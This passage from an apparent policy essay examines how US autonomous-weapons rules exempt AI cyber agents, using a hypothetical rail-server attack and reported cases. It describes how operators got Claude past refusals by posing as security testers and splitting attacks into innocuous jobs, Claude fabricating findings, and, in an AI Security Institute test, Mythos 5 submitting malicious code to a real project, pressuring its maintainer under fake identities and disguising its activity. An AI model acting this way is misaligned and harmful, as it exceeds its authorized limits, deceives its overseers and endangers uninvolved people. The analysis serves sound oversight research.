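### If the directive covered cyber

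If the Pentagon deleted the cyber exemption and treated an autonomous cyber agent as a weapon system, the agent in the rail case would look semi-autonomous, because the officer selected one server and the agent is supposed to attack only that one. It would not need senior review.

The directive calls a weapon autonomous if it *can* select and engage targets alone, but semi-autonomous if somebody *intends* it to engage only targets that a person has chosen. An agent built on a general language model fits both definitions, because the same software that attacks a named server could also be told to find one. The rules on senior review depend on intention, and exempt a weapon that has no mode in which it is meant to act autonomously. Physical weapons already raise this problem. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's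 Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a whole attack themselves, but whose operators make the final decision to strike. The drones are semi-autonomous largely because of how people choose to use them.

With a cyber agent, a change in the wording of the order could be enough to change its class:

| What the order names | Likely class | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| The rail server | Semi-autonomous | No |
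| Four particular servers that run the army's timetable | Semi-autonomous, as a specific target group | No |
| Any machine running a certain scheduling program | Autonomous | Yes, unless an exception applies |
| Whatever the agent judges to be useful to the enemy's railways | Autonomous | Yes, unless an exception applies |

ECHOTRIBBLE, the Army's planned offensive agent, could count as semi-autonomous or autonomous under the directive's definitions, depending on whether its triggers specify particular machines or only a kind of machine.

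Even an agent that counted as autonomous might avoid senior review under the exception for non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Stopping a scheduling program on a server seems to fit that description well. Because the exception refers to a separate directive on non-lethal weapons, a Pentagon lawyer could argue that it was never meant to cover hacking tools. But anyone who wants to bring cyber agents under senior review would have to deal with this exception as well as the cyber clause.

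Even under the lighter route, somebody would have to test the agent realistically, including for unexpected behaviour, and keep monitoring whether changes to the software or its surroundings called for new tests. Lawyers would review the agent, and officials would have to document why it did not need senior approval. The testing duties apply however the Army buys the weapon, so a quick competition run by an outside nonprofit, as in ECHOTRIBBLE's case, would not avoid them.

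The most useful provision for the rail case is probably the one that would require an agent to stop or contact an operator if it could not reach the server within the commander's limits. An agent that had to keep silent could only stop. But the provision works only if the commander has set limits, and the officer who wrote "neutralize" set none on the route or the effect. The agent could therefore cross the hospital's systems without exceeding any limit in the order. The specific check on "risks to non-targets" is part of the senior review, which this agent would not go through.

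### A line drawn for missiles

Treating target selection as the main decision makes sense for a guided missile. The crew loads a particular warhead, so the means of attack is fixed before launch, and the missile's flight usually harms nobody. Once a person has chosen the target and the moment, the computer mostly just steers, and anyone who knows the weapon can estimate the damage quite well from what is near the point of impact.

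A cyber agent, by contrast, reaches its target through other people's computers and chooses its means as it goes. If its order is as loose as the officer's, it also chooses the effect. The choice of target rules out some terrible outcomes, such as an attack on the hospital for its own sake, but it determines much less of the harm than it does for a missile. The directive's main dividing line would put the agent in the class that gets less scrutiny.

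The directive does not rely on classification alone. Commanders must take care with every weapon, and designers must make "unintended engagements" less likely, a term that includes unacceptable collateral damage. A defender of the line could fairly point to these duties, and could add that people also argue about what a missile does on the way to its target. Neither point explains why senior officials should look closely at a machine that chooses among tanks, but not at one that chooses among civilian companies' computers in order to reach a target.

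One way to keep the distinction is to read "engage" broadly. If breaking into the laptop is an engagement, the agent selected that target itself and is autonomous after all. The directive doesn't define "engage", but its definition of an unintended engagement refers to "the use of force". Copying a password from a laptop probably isn't a use of force. Disabling the security software is a closer case.

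The categories are also hard to apply on physical battlefields. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical swarm of drones sent against a particular formation of tanks, which scatters before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one by one, and whether the commander's original choice still covers what they hit. The same article notes that the Pentagon's definitions do not make clear how to classify "agentic" systems, meaning AI that plans and carries out several steps. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, goes further and argues for treating the software that runs an attack, from finding the target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. That would shift attention towards the decisions a cyber agent makes, but it would not by itself remove the exemption.

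A bill from Senator Adam Schiff, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, suggests a better test for such agents. It would require limits on a weapon's targets, its authorized actions, and where, when and in what context it operates. The weapon could not widen these limits without explicit human authorization. Under such a rule, an order that only named the server would be incomplete. The bill's definitions do not exclude cyberspace, but someone would still have to decide whether a hacking program counts as a "weapon system".

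### The revision of 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs the military and the intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave the Secretary of War, as the administration calls the defence secretary, 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09, and it requires the secretary to review the directive every year after that. The memorandum does not mention the cyber exemption, and it also calls for a classified annex.

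The Pentagon does not appear to have publicly announced a new version, so it is unclear whether it met the deadline or whether the exemption survived. The latest known text dates from January 2023 and is the source of the phrase "cyberspace capabilities". The Congressional Research Service's primer of March 2026 still uses the 2012 wording, which defines an autonomous weapon by the absence of a "human operator". As Human Rights Watch (2023) noted, the later text drops "human" but defines an operator as a person, so the change makes no practical difference.

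Congress should know more than the public does, because the Pentagon must by law tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days and explain it. Lawmakers have also used the annual defence act, the NDAA, to require yearly reports on the lethal autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves and deploys, and notice of every waiver (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). The reports and notices apply to systems the directive covers, so the exemption probably keeps cyber agents out of them. The Pentagon tells the public little even about covered weapons. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of "any particular weapon system".

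Members of Congress want to put more of this into law. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the next defence act would write the review process into statute and spell out what human judgment requires, including supervision, a way to stop the weapon, and records of how it selected its targets. The House committee's draft leaves more to the Pentagon but would extend the directive to mission planning. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change" (*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*).

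Not all of these proposals would cover cyber operations. Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, parts of which went into the Senate draft, requires human responsibility over the "use of force" and defines that as kinetic force. An agent that erased the rail server's disks would not be using force under that definition, so the bill would recreate the directive's cyber exemption without mentioning cyberspace.

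NSPM-11 may matter more to cyber agents than the revision it ordered. It requires that all AI the national security agencies adopt be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". That passage makes no exception for cyber. An agent that reports back as little as possible and then deletes itself is hard to reconcile with that requirement. But the memorandum leaves the details to later guidance, so the Pentagon could argue that tests and limits before launch are enough. The classified annex could also say something different.

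### What governs cyber operations instead

Cyber operations are exempt from the directive but still subject to other rules. The public ones mostly concern who may approve an operation and who must be told about it. Presidential Policy Directive 20, which President Obama signed in October 2012 and Edward Snowden leaked the following year, required the president's approval for operations likely to have significant consequences. In 2018 President Trump replaced it with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, which allows the president to delegate more of these decisions to the defence secretary. The Biden administration later revised the process. The memorandum's text is classified, so outsiders can't tell whether it treats an autonomous agent differently from a human team.

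US military doctrine treats cyberattacks more like other attacks than the directive does. The 2018 edition of *Cyberspace Operations*, the armed forces' joint doctrine, describes a cyberattack as a form of "fires", a category that includes artillery and air strikes, and calls for commanders to coordinate it with the rest of their targeting. On that view, the officer's order against the rail server belongs in the same process as an order to bomb the tracks, in which planners develop the target, lawyers advise, and a commander with the right authority approves. This process can produce an order as careful as the revised one in the rail case. But under target-only authorization, the agent makes much of the plan after the order is approved, so the planners, lawyers and commander can't review that part beforehand.

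The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* also applies the usual legal review of new weapons to those that use cyber capabilities, while noting that not every cyber capability is a weapon. In such a review, lawyers mainly check whether a weapon is unlawful in itself, for example because nobody could aim it at a military target. An agent that can follow an order to attack one server would probably pass. But lawyers who examined it months earlier could not have known whether it would lock a hospital's storage on a particular night.

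Federal law requires the defence secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 48 hours after certain sensitive cyber operations, and to report the results of legal reviews of cyberweapons every quarter. The defence act for 2026 also orders the head of Cyber Command to establish processes for planning, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). The rules of engagement for particular operations are normally secret.

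These rules do more for accountability than for predictability. They should make it possible to name the person who approved an operation, but they have no public equivalent of the directive's requirement for evidence that this kind of machine stays within its commander's intentions. NSPM-11 requires common methods for testing AI across the national security agencies, which could provide some of that evidence, but the agencies may classify those methods too.

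### The talks in Geneva

International negotiators have left much the same gap. The expert group that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons works on *lethal* autonomous weapon systems. Governments have not agreed on a definition, but the Congressional Research Service gives a typical description, in which sensors and algorithms identify a target and an onboard weapon destroys it. A cyber agent that halts a train timetable has no onboard weapon and need not kill anyone. The group's 2019 guiding principles mention cyber mainly as a danger to autonomous weapons, which an enemy might hack or feed false data. The US directive likewise lists enemy cyberattacks among the possible causes of a weapon's failure.

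Governments discuss cyber operations in a separate UN process on information security. It deals mainly with how states should behave, for instance towards each other's hospitals and power grids, and much less with how closely a person must control the tools they use. As a result, neither this process nor the talks on autonomous weapons fully cover autonomous cyber agents.

The expert group was due to report to the treaty's Review Conference in November 2026. The UN had aimed for a binding treaty on fully autonomous weapons that year, but Just Security wrote in July that the main goals remained unmet, partly because governments disagreed about definitions. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a text. The United States does not support the ban that about 30 countries want, and argues that automated targeting can spare civilians.

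The United States has promoted a legally non-binding alternative, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which 58 states had endorsed by November 2024. The declaration covers military AI in general, so its principles would apply to a cyber agent.

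## What it means to choose a target in a computer network

An artillery officer who chooses a bridge can point to it on a map, and everyone else will know which bridge is meant. In the rail case, the order names a server, but it could have named the army's railway command, the command's whole network, the login of the clerk who edits the timetable, the work of scheduling trains, or the timetable itself. Any of these would be a choice of target, but they leave the agent very different amounts to decide.

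### From an organization to a set of data

| The order names | In the rail case | What the agent still decides, besides the route |
|---|---|---|
| An organization | The enemy's railway command | Which networks, machines and data to attack, and what to do to them |
| A network | All the command's systems in the data centre | Which machines matter, and what to do to them |
| A machine | The rail server | What to do to the server |
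| An account | The timetable clerk's login | How to get it, where to use it and for what |
| A function | Scheduling troop trains | Which machines do this work, and how to stop them |
| A set of data | Next week's timetable | Which copies to reach, and whether to read, alter or erase them |

Naming an organization is the least precise way to describe a target. The railway command probably keeps timetables, payroll records, email and staff medical files, some on its own machines and some on rented ones. An agent ordered to attack "the railway command" would have to decide which of these count as part of the target. Naming a network leaves the agent less to decide, but networks rarely have clear boundaries. In the data centre, the administration company's console connects the command's machines to those of every other customer.

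Naming a machine removes most of that choice, but the word "machine" can be ambiguous. Many servers are virtual machines, programs that imitate a computer, and several can run on one physical computer. If the rail server were one of these, the agent could shut down either the virtual machine or the whole physical computer, along with anything else running on it. Naming an account sometimes narrows the target further, but an administrator's login opens every machine that its owner manages, so an order to take over one account can affect more machines than an order to attack one server.

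Functions and data are closer to what the officer wants to target, but they can move. Suppose the army switches its scheduling program to a backup server an hour before the attack. An agent ordered to disable the original server would hit a machine that no longer matters, while an agent ordered to stop the scheduling would follow the program to the backup, even if the army was renting space on a hospital's server. The officer would have approved the purpose without considering that server.

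Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, suggest one way to grade such orders. They define an autonomous cyber weapon as a system that picks its own targets from a set that a state has authorized, and chooses its actions without anyone approving each engagement. On one of their five scores for human control, a system gets full marks if the state could list all the possible targets in advance, and zero if the state could not tell at the time of authorization how the system would select them. An order for one server scores well, and an order for an organization scores badly. But the score covers little of the agent's route, because a complete list of targets can leave out every machine the agent breaks into before it reaches them.

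Somebody must also have looked inside the network before an officer can describe a target precisely. Armies normally do much of this reconnaissance before they approve a target. *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a 230-page Pentagon manual on identifying and approving targets, which warns that carelessness at this stage can damage the country's strategic position. If the officer leaves the reconnaissance to the agent, the order may have to name a whole organization, because nobody yet knows enough to name anything smaller.

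### The machines on the way

The final target is the system the officer wants the operation to affect. In the rail case this is one server, but the agent also enters the technician's laptop and the company's management console, neither of which belongs to the enemy army.

Nobody says that a missile's crew targeted the farms it flew over, and the same reasoning applies to the routers that carry an agent's traffic along with everyone else's. It doesn't apply to the machines that the agent takes over, because their owners are left with compromised computers even though the real target was somewhere else, and a second intruder may find the same opening.

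The damage along the way can exceed the damage at the target. In 2017 a destructive program called NotPetya entered Ukrainian companies through their tax software and then spread by itself. Nayak and colleagues cite an estimate of $10 billion in damage across 65 countries, and note that the program had no built-in way to abort. US prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over it. NotPetya followed fixed rules and copied itself wherever it could, whereas an AI agent that considers each hop could be much more selective. The case shows that choosing a target, here roughly "Ukraine", may mean little when nothing limits the route.

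Some of the machines on the way may be in neutral countries. Suppose the technician lives in one. The Hague Convention of 1907 on neutrality in land warfare forbids armies to move troops or munitions across neutral territory, but does not require a neutral state to stop them from using its telegraph and telephone cables. Sending data through a neutral country's cables looks a lot like using its telegraph. Taking over a laptop there and attacking from it looks more like moving troops across its territory, though the drafters did not have such attacks in mind.

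The agent may infer which country the laptop is in from its internet address, which often gives a rough location. But an address can indicate the wrong country, and cloud companies move their customers' data between countries. Under target-only authorization, a person chooses which enemy system to attack but leaves the agent to decide whose territory to attack it from.

### GTG-1002

The best-documented example of people choosing targets and an AI doing most of the rest is a 2025 spying campaign. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company labels GTG-1002, and considers to be sponsored by the Chinese state, used its model Claude to break into other organizations' networks. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September and investigated it for ten days, banning accounts as it found them. The group targeted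 roughly 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded and estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work.

The operators built their system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and connected it to hacking tools that anyone can download. The system split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a server or testing a password, and handed them to separate instances of Claude. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were testing a client's defences.

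Each operation began when a person entered a target. Claude then did the reconnaissance with almost no guidance, often against several organizations at once. In one successful intrusion, it mapped the victim's internal network and picked out the databases and other systems that looked most valuable.

A person had to approve exploitation. In Anthropic's example, Claude worked for one to four hours. It scanned the victim's systems, found a flaw that let an outsider make a server send requests for them, wrote a program to exploit the flaw, checked that it would work, and produced a report. A human operator spent two to ten minutes on the report and approved the attack. Claude then broke in and started listing the services inside.

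Once inside, Claude collected credentials, tried them on other systems and worked out what each one gave access to. Anthropic calls this "self-directed targeting based on discovered infrastructure". Its account is less clear about how much people decided at this stage. In one passage, Anthropic writes that people authorized the use of stolen credentials for lateral movement. In another, it says they only reviewed the credentials and approved access to "particularly sensitive systems". If the second version is right, Claude moved among the less sensitive systems without human approval.

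Data theft required separate approval. In a second example, Claude worked for two to six hours. It logged in to a database with stolen credentials, mapped its structure, extracted scrambled passwords, and identified the most powerful accounts. It then created a new account as a hidden way back in, downloaded the results, and sorted them by their value to an intelligence service. A person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing this work and approved what to take out of the network. Claude had already created the hidden account by then, so the operator could still decide what to steal but not whether Claude should tamper with the victim's database.

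Claude also kept notes throughout, which let operators resume an intrusion after a break or pass it to a colleague. Anthropic found signs that the group handed its access to other teams after the first operation had met its goals.

People worked mostly at the top row of the table above. They chose the organizations, and Claude chose the machines, accounts and data inside them. A spy agency may be content with that, since it often doesn't know what a victim has until somebody looks. An army that wants to disable something has more reason to worry, because a wrong choice inside the organization could do irreversible harm.

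The operators nevertheless kept more control than the officer in the rail case. They had to approve the move from reconnaissance to exploitation, at least some uses of stolen credentials, and the final removal of data. So GTG-1002 is not an example of target-only authorization, although people often describe it as an almost fully autonomous attack. The operators were foreign spies under no known obligation to keep meaningful human control, but they still found it useful to stop the agent at the main steps and check.

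They may have had a practical reason. Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data", according to Anthropic. It claimed to have credentials that turned out not to work, and presented public information as an important discovery. Operators had to verify its results, which Anthropic regarded as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It also raises doubts about the gates themselves. Somebody who approves an exploit after two minutes with a report from Claude is mostly trusting the report. In the two examples the person's time came to at most a sixth of Claude's, and possibly to about one percent. (Whether people could keep up such reviews across many operations is a question about the cost of approval gates.)

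PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* reports that some security experts doubted Claude had been so autonomous. Dan Tentler, a co-founder of the security company Phobos Group, wanted to see logs and asked why the model gave attackers what they wanted 90 percent of the time when other users got refusals and nonsense. Bob Rudis of the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence thought the tools sped things up for a tiny fraction of attackers without fundamentally changing how attacks work, and suggested that hype was good for business. PC Gamer also notes that Anthropic's full report applies the 80 to 90 percent figure to "tactical operations", whereas its website applies it to the whole campaign.

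These complaints about the evidence are fair. Anthropic inferred Claude's share from the speed, number and pattern of requests. It could see only what happened on its own service, so the estimate would miss any work the operators did elsewhere. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, an entry in a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques, lists the individual steps but appears to rely on Anthropic's account rather than independent evidence. The false identities and the small, harmless-looking jobs partly answer Tentler's question. The doubts about ability are also weaker now that newer models have solved the Zero Energy range.

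None of this establishes exactly what Claude did in September 2025. But if Anthropic overstated the autonomy, people made more of the decisions than it reported, and the campaign was even further from target-only authorization. The doubts matter more for the other lesson, that the AI directed its own targeting inside the victims' networks, because that lesson rests almost entirely on Anthropic's reading of its own records.

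### When software proposes the target

The spies who used Claude seem to have thought of the 30 organizations themselves, but armies increasingly use software to suggest targets. Suppose a program analyzed intercepted messages, concluded that a particular server scheduled the enemy's troop trains, and showed it to an officer with a button marked "approve". The officer would still make the one decision that target-only authorization requires, but it would be a much smaller decision. Roff and Moyes would not count it as control if the officer pressed the button without understanding why the program recommended that server.

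The best-known example concerns people rather than computers. In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 reported that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants and potential bombing targets. *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026) recounts that operators reportedly approved each suggestion in about 20 seconds. According to +972's sources, operators often used that time only to check that the person was a man. Just Security cites the reporting as a case of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a computer even when other evidence contradicts it, because operators often treated Lavender's output as if a human had made the decision.

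The Israeli army disputed this account. It said Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, not a list of people soldiers could attack, and denied using AI to identify militants. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful.

The two accounts are partly compatible, because an army can require an independent check that its officers skip when they have a long list and little time. To settle the matter, outsiders would need records of how long each review took, what evidence the analyst opened, and how often the analyst said no. Without those records, they have only the allegation from anonymous officers and the army's description of its own rules. The pressure on reviewers is easier to establish. The Cipher Brief's *Futuristic Targeting Is Already Here* relays reporting that Israeli forces went from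 identifying 10 targets in 10 days to identifying 100 in the same time. Each target gets less attention unless the number of reviewers also grows tenfold.

The American campaign against Iran in 2026 raises similar questions. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude, through a targeting platform called the Maven Smart System, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that US forces hit the same number of targets in that time. The match may be a coincidence, or people may have confused one count with the other as they repeated it. If both counts are right and refer to the same targets, people rejected very few of the software's proposals. That could be because the proposals were excellent, but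 it would be alarming if the reason was that nobody had time to look at them.

Defense One (2026) reported that an Anthropic official's main worry was that the company had not validated Claude as reliable for compiling target lists. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, cites reports that the Pentagon's AI also assessed whether attacks on the proposed targets would be legal. If so, software could have given an officer both the target and the legal argument for attacking it.

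The Pentagon maintains that people make the decisions. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators that "AI is not making lethal decisions", CNN reported, and an official told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) defends this view, arguing that AI has changed how human judgment works in targeting without replacing it. This view may well be right about who gives the final approval. The critics mostly accept that a person approved each strike, but they doubt that the person had the time and information to do anything but approve it.

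American doctrine is also changing. On 25 June 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had in April approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine, the armed forces' common guide to selecting and attacking targets. The Pentagon has not published it, and the latest public edition dates from 2018. Wondrasek quotes a passage from the new text that provides for "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine treats these as a step beyond today's systems with a human in the loop. It also warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight and says that AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas, but it apparently offers no ethical guidelines for dealing with them.

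The size of this change is unclear because "actions" could mean several things. Wondrasek takes the doctrine to mean that AI could initiate strikes while a commander watches and holds a veto. Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, gives a milder account of Bloomberg's report, in which AI could start certain steps of the targeting process under human supervision. Those steps might be as minor as sending a drone for a second look. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously, and that military leaders keep control of every engagement. But this statement describes current tools, and the doctrine is supposed to guide future ones. The milder reading fits the official's statement better, but outsiders cannot confirm it while the doctrine's text stays secret.

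Even on the milder reading, the doctrine could weaken the one decision that target-only authorization leaves to a person. If software starts the process and a person only watches, a target could be accepted because nobody objected, whereas an officer who has to type a server's name must at least have some reason to think of it.

A commander can still make a real choice when software proposes the target. Human analysts have always suggested targets to commanders, who rarely repeat the analysts' work. The test is whether the commander could find out that a suggestion was wrong and would then refuse it. Small Wars Journal similarly argues that an operator who can't explain why the software recommended a target can't validate it, and that one with only seconds to veto a machine's decision becomes a "procedural cog".

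Those tests are harder to pass in a network than on a battlefield. An officer can recognize a tank in a drone's camera feed, but one server looks much like another, and this one is a military target because of the work it does. The officer can learn what that work is only from records, intercepted traffic or somebody who has been inside. To check the proposal, the officer therefore needs a second source, such as an informant in the railway command or an analyst who has read the raw intercepts and knows how the army numbers its trains.

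The check matters most when the same AI agent both proposes the target and attacks it. If the agent has mistaken a freight company's server for the army's, it will probably make the same mistake when it attacks. Only the officer is in a position to catch the error, but cannot do so from the agent's description of the server alone.

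## Whether the person who authorizes can predict what the agent will do

Suppose a second source confirms that the server schedules the enemy's troop trains. The officer has chosen the right machine but still doesn't know what the agent will do to reach it.

To pass the predictability test, an officer must predict the agent's final effect, its route, and whether it will stay within its instructions. The effect might be a one-day halt or a set of erased disks. The route covers which machines the agent will go through, whose they are, and what it will change on the way. An officer can get one of these predictions right and the others wrong. For example, an agent might halt the program exactly as ordered after breaking into a neutral country's phone company, or it might cross only the machines on its list and then do something to the server that nobody wanted.

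The officer doesn't need to be certain what the agent will do, but can't weigh a risk without some estimate of how likely it is. If testers had found that the agent locks shared storage in one operation out of twenty, the officer could weigh that risk against the value of stopping the trains.

### The guided missile

Defenders of target-only authorization can argue that if choosing the target is enough to control a guided missile, it should be enough to control an agent. Nobody steers the missile after launch, yet few people would deny that its crew controls it.

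The comparison depends on what people know about missiles. The crew knows roughly how the missile will fly and what its warhead does. Engineers have fired enough missiles of the same type, in conditions similar enough to combat, to know how often they miss and by how much.

These facts let a crew calculate how likely a shot is to miss by a given distance. Engineers describe a weapon's accuracy by its circular error probable, or CEP, the radius of the circle around the aim point in which half the shots land. If the misses scatter in the usual bell-shaped pattern, the chance of landing within a distance r of the aim point is 1 − (1/2)^k, where k is the square of r divided by the CEP. With a CEP of 10 metres, about 94% of shots land within 20 metres and 99.8% within 30. An officer who also knows the blast radius can draw a circle on a map and count the houses inside it.

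Almost none of this applies to an agent in a network that nobody has mapped. Nobody can know the agent's route before it finds one, and its errors aren't confined to a fixed radius. If the technician's laptop is well protected, the agent may next try to get in through a software supplier on another continent. Analysts can make the agent somewhat more predictable by mapping the network first, as they did for the revised order in the rail case, though the map may be out of date by the time the agent arrives.

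A commander can supply the equivalent of a fixed warhead by specifying the effect, as the revised order does.

Testing is a less reliable way to predict what an agent will do than what a missile will do. A missile test is informative because air and gravity are the same at the firing range as at the front. An agent that behaved well in fifty simulated networks may meet something in another that its testers never thought of, and respond by inventing a method, which a missile can't do. Agents also change faster than missiles. A new version of the underlying model, or a rewritten set of instructions, can alter an agent's behavior enough to make old test results a poor guide.

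### Stuxnet

One cyber weapon, Stuxnet, did resemble a missile in its effect. Security researchers discovered the worm in 2010, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel. Its makers wrote their target, the centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, into the code. Engineers at the security company Symantec took the worm apart and found that it looked for certain Siemens industrial controllers connected to at least 33 frequency converters, devices that set the speed of a motor, from either of two manufacturers. The motors also had to be running at the high speeds that centrifuges need. Stuxnet changed the motors' speed if all these conditions were met and otherwise left the machinery alone.

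Its makers had reportedly tested it on centrifuges of the same design, so they could predict its effect about as well as a missile crew can, and perhaps better.

Stuxnet spread beyond its target, although its makers had tried to limit this. A copy on a USB stick erased itself after infecting three machines, and the whole worm was due to stop spreading in June 2012. Symantec estimated that Stuxnet had infected about 100,000 computers by late September 2010, roughly 40% of them outside Iran. It traced the infections it studied to five organizations in Iran, which the attackers had apparently used to reach a plant with no internet connection. The worm also spread from those organizations to companies with no connection to uranium.

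Most of those companies suffered little beyond having to clean their computers. Stuxnet's narrow effect largely made up for its unpredictable route, which is a fair argument for choosing the target carefully and worrying less about the rest. But this worked because Stuxnet's designers defined the target by technical conditions that the worm checked on every machine. A person who names a server in an order to an AI agent defines the target much less precisely.

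An AI agent would probably have the opposite strengths. It could consider each hop and infect ten machines instead of 100,000, but its final action would not be fixed unless someone built in that constraint. Designers could use an agent to find the way in and a fixed program to produce the effect only on a machine that matched the order. The officer could then predict the effect, and the main remaining concern would be the agent's route.

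A commando raid may be a better comparison than a missile for how a cyber agent reaches its target. A commander who sends soldiers to destroy a bridge doesn't know which path they will take or whom they will meet, and may be unable to reach them by radio. The commander can still be confident that they won't burn down a village to get there, because they have trained together, know what the army punishes, and understand much that the order leaves out. An officer who authorizes an agent whose route nobody can foresee has to rely on it in the same way, and needs evidence that it stays within bounds.

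### What happened in July 2026

The best public evidence comes from an accident at the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British body that built the Zero Energy range. In late July 2026, AISI was comparing two cyber ranges by having AI agents try to retrieve a protected piece of data, the "flag", from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, testers ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. They gave the agents access to the open internet, partly so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In effect, the testers chose a target, ruled some actions out of bounds and left the rest to the agents.

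In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organizations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 from Anthropic's Mythos 5.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means reaching people by corrupting software they install. It submitted a change containing malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. The maintainer refused the code. AISI noticed only because the agent had used Tor, an anonymity network, which set off a general security alarm. Staff then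 stopped all the runs within about an hour. They found no evidence of real-world harm, but AISI admits that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

Mythos 5 was after the flag the whole time, so it kept to the target the testers had chosen. But they did not foresee that it would look for a way in through someone unconnected with the exercise. That person is in much the same position as the technician in the rail case.

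The testers were partly to blame. AISI hadn't told the agents not to use the internet this way or trick people, because it didn't think models with safety training needed to be told. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task appear impossible to solve without going out of bounds. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

The same model also behaved differently from one run to the next. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that something went wrong in 9 of 43 runs. At that rate, a tester who tried the model five times would have had about a 30% chance of seeing nothing wrong. This estimate treats the runs as independent, which isn't quite right, since some agents found and reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind. An officer would therefore learn very little from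 one or two successful demonstrations.

### The replays

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested for AISI whether Mythos 5 had misunderstood its situation. It was in a hacking exercise and described the maintainer as a "persona", so it may have mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. If so, better information would have stopped it.

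Agents on long tasks periodically replace their working record with a summary, because a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise and that the agent was on the real internet. Then they let the model continue for up to 50 turns, with a simulator generating the results of its commands so that nobody could be harmed. They ran 25 trials at each of nine levels of clarification. They also gave the model the same summaries and asked it directly whether attacking would hurt a real person and whether it was out of bounds.

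With about four of the added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered both questions correctly but went on attacking. Even with all 16, it continued to prepare or carry out an attack in every trial.

Next, the researchers added a section to the summary that explicitly told the model not to attack. Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 trials. That may overstate the problem, because operators would normally put such a ban in the agent's main instructions, where the model might be more likely to follow it. With so few trials, the true attack rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%.

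To predict what the agent will do, the officer could question it before launch: "Would you cut off a hospital's records to stop this server?" A sensible answer would be weak evidence of what the agent would do in the third hour of an intrusion, with every easier route closed. Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap between what models said and what they did in six of the seven they compared. The size of the gap depended on the wording, though, and when they asked only whether the maintainer was real, it was clear in three models, all Anthropic's.

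The researchers suspect "motivated reasoning". Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be simulated because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such files. It also argued that because the exercise had to be solvable, the only remaining route must be intended. All the clearly invalid arguments they catalogued supported continuing. The researchers think training may have rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, but they had no access to the training data and treat this as a hypothesis.

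Both studies come from interested parties, since AISI was investigating its own accident and Anthropic its own product, but neither was lenient. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic found severe overreach and dishonesty. AISI has also given its transcripts to METR, an independent evaluator, for review.

### Newer models, and models that notice the test

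To find out whether July was a fluke, AISI built 100 simulated hacking challenges. Each had a named target and a record of failed attempts, and each offered a possible route through some outsider's software. Järviniemi and colleagues report how often eight models went as far as trying to deliver malicious code to the outsider, and why the models usually stopped when they did stop:

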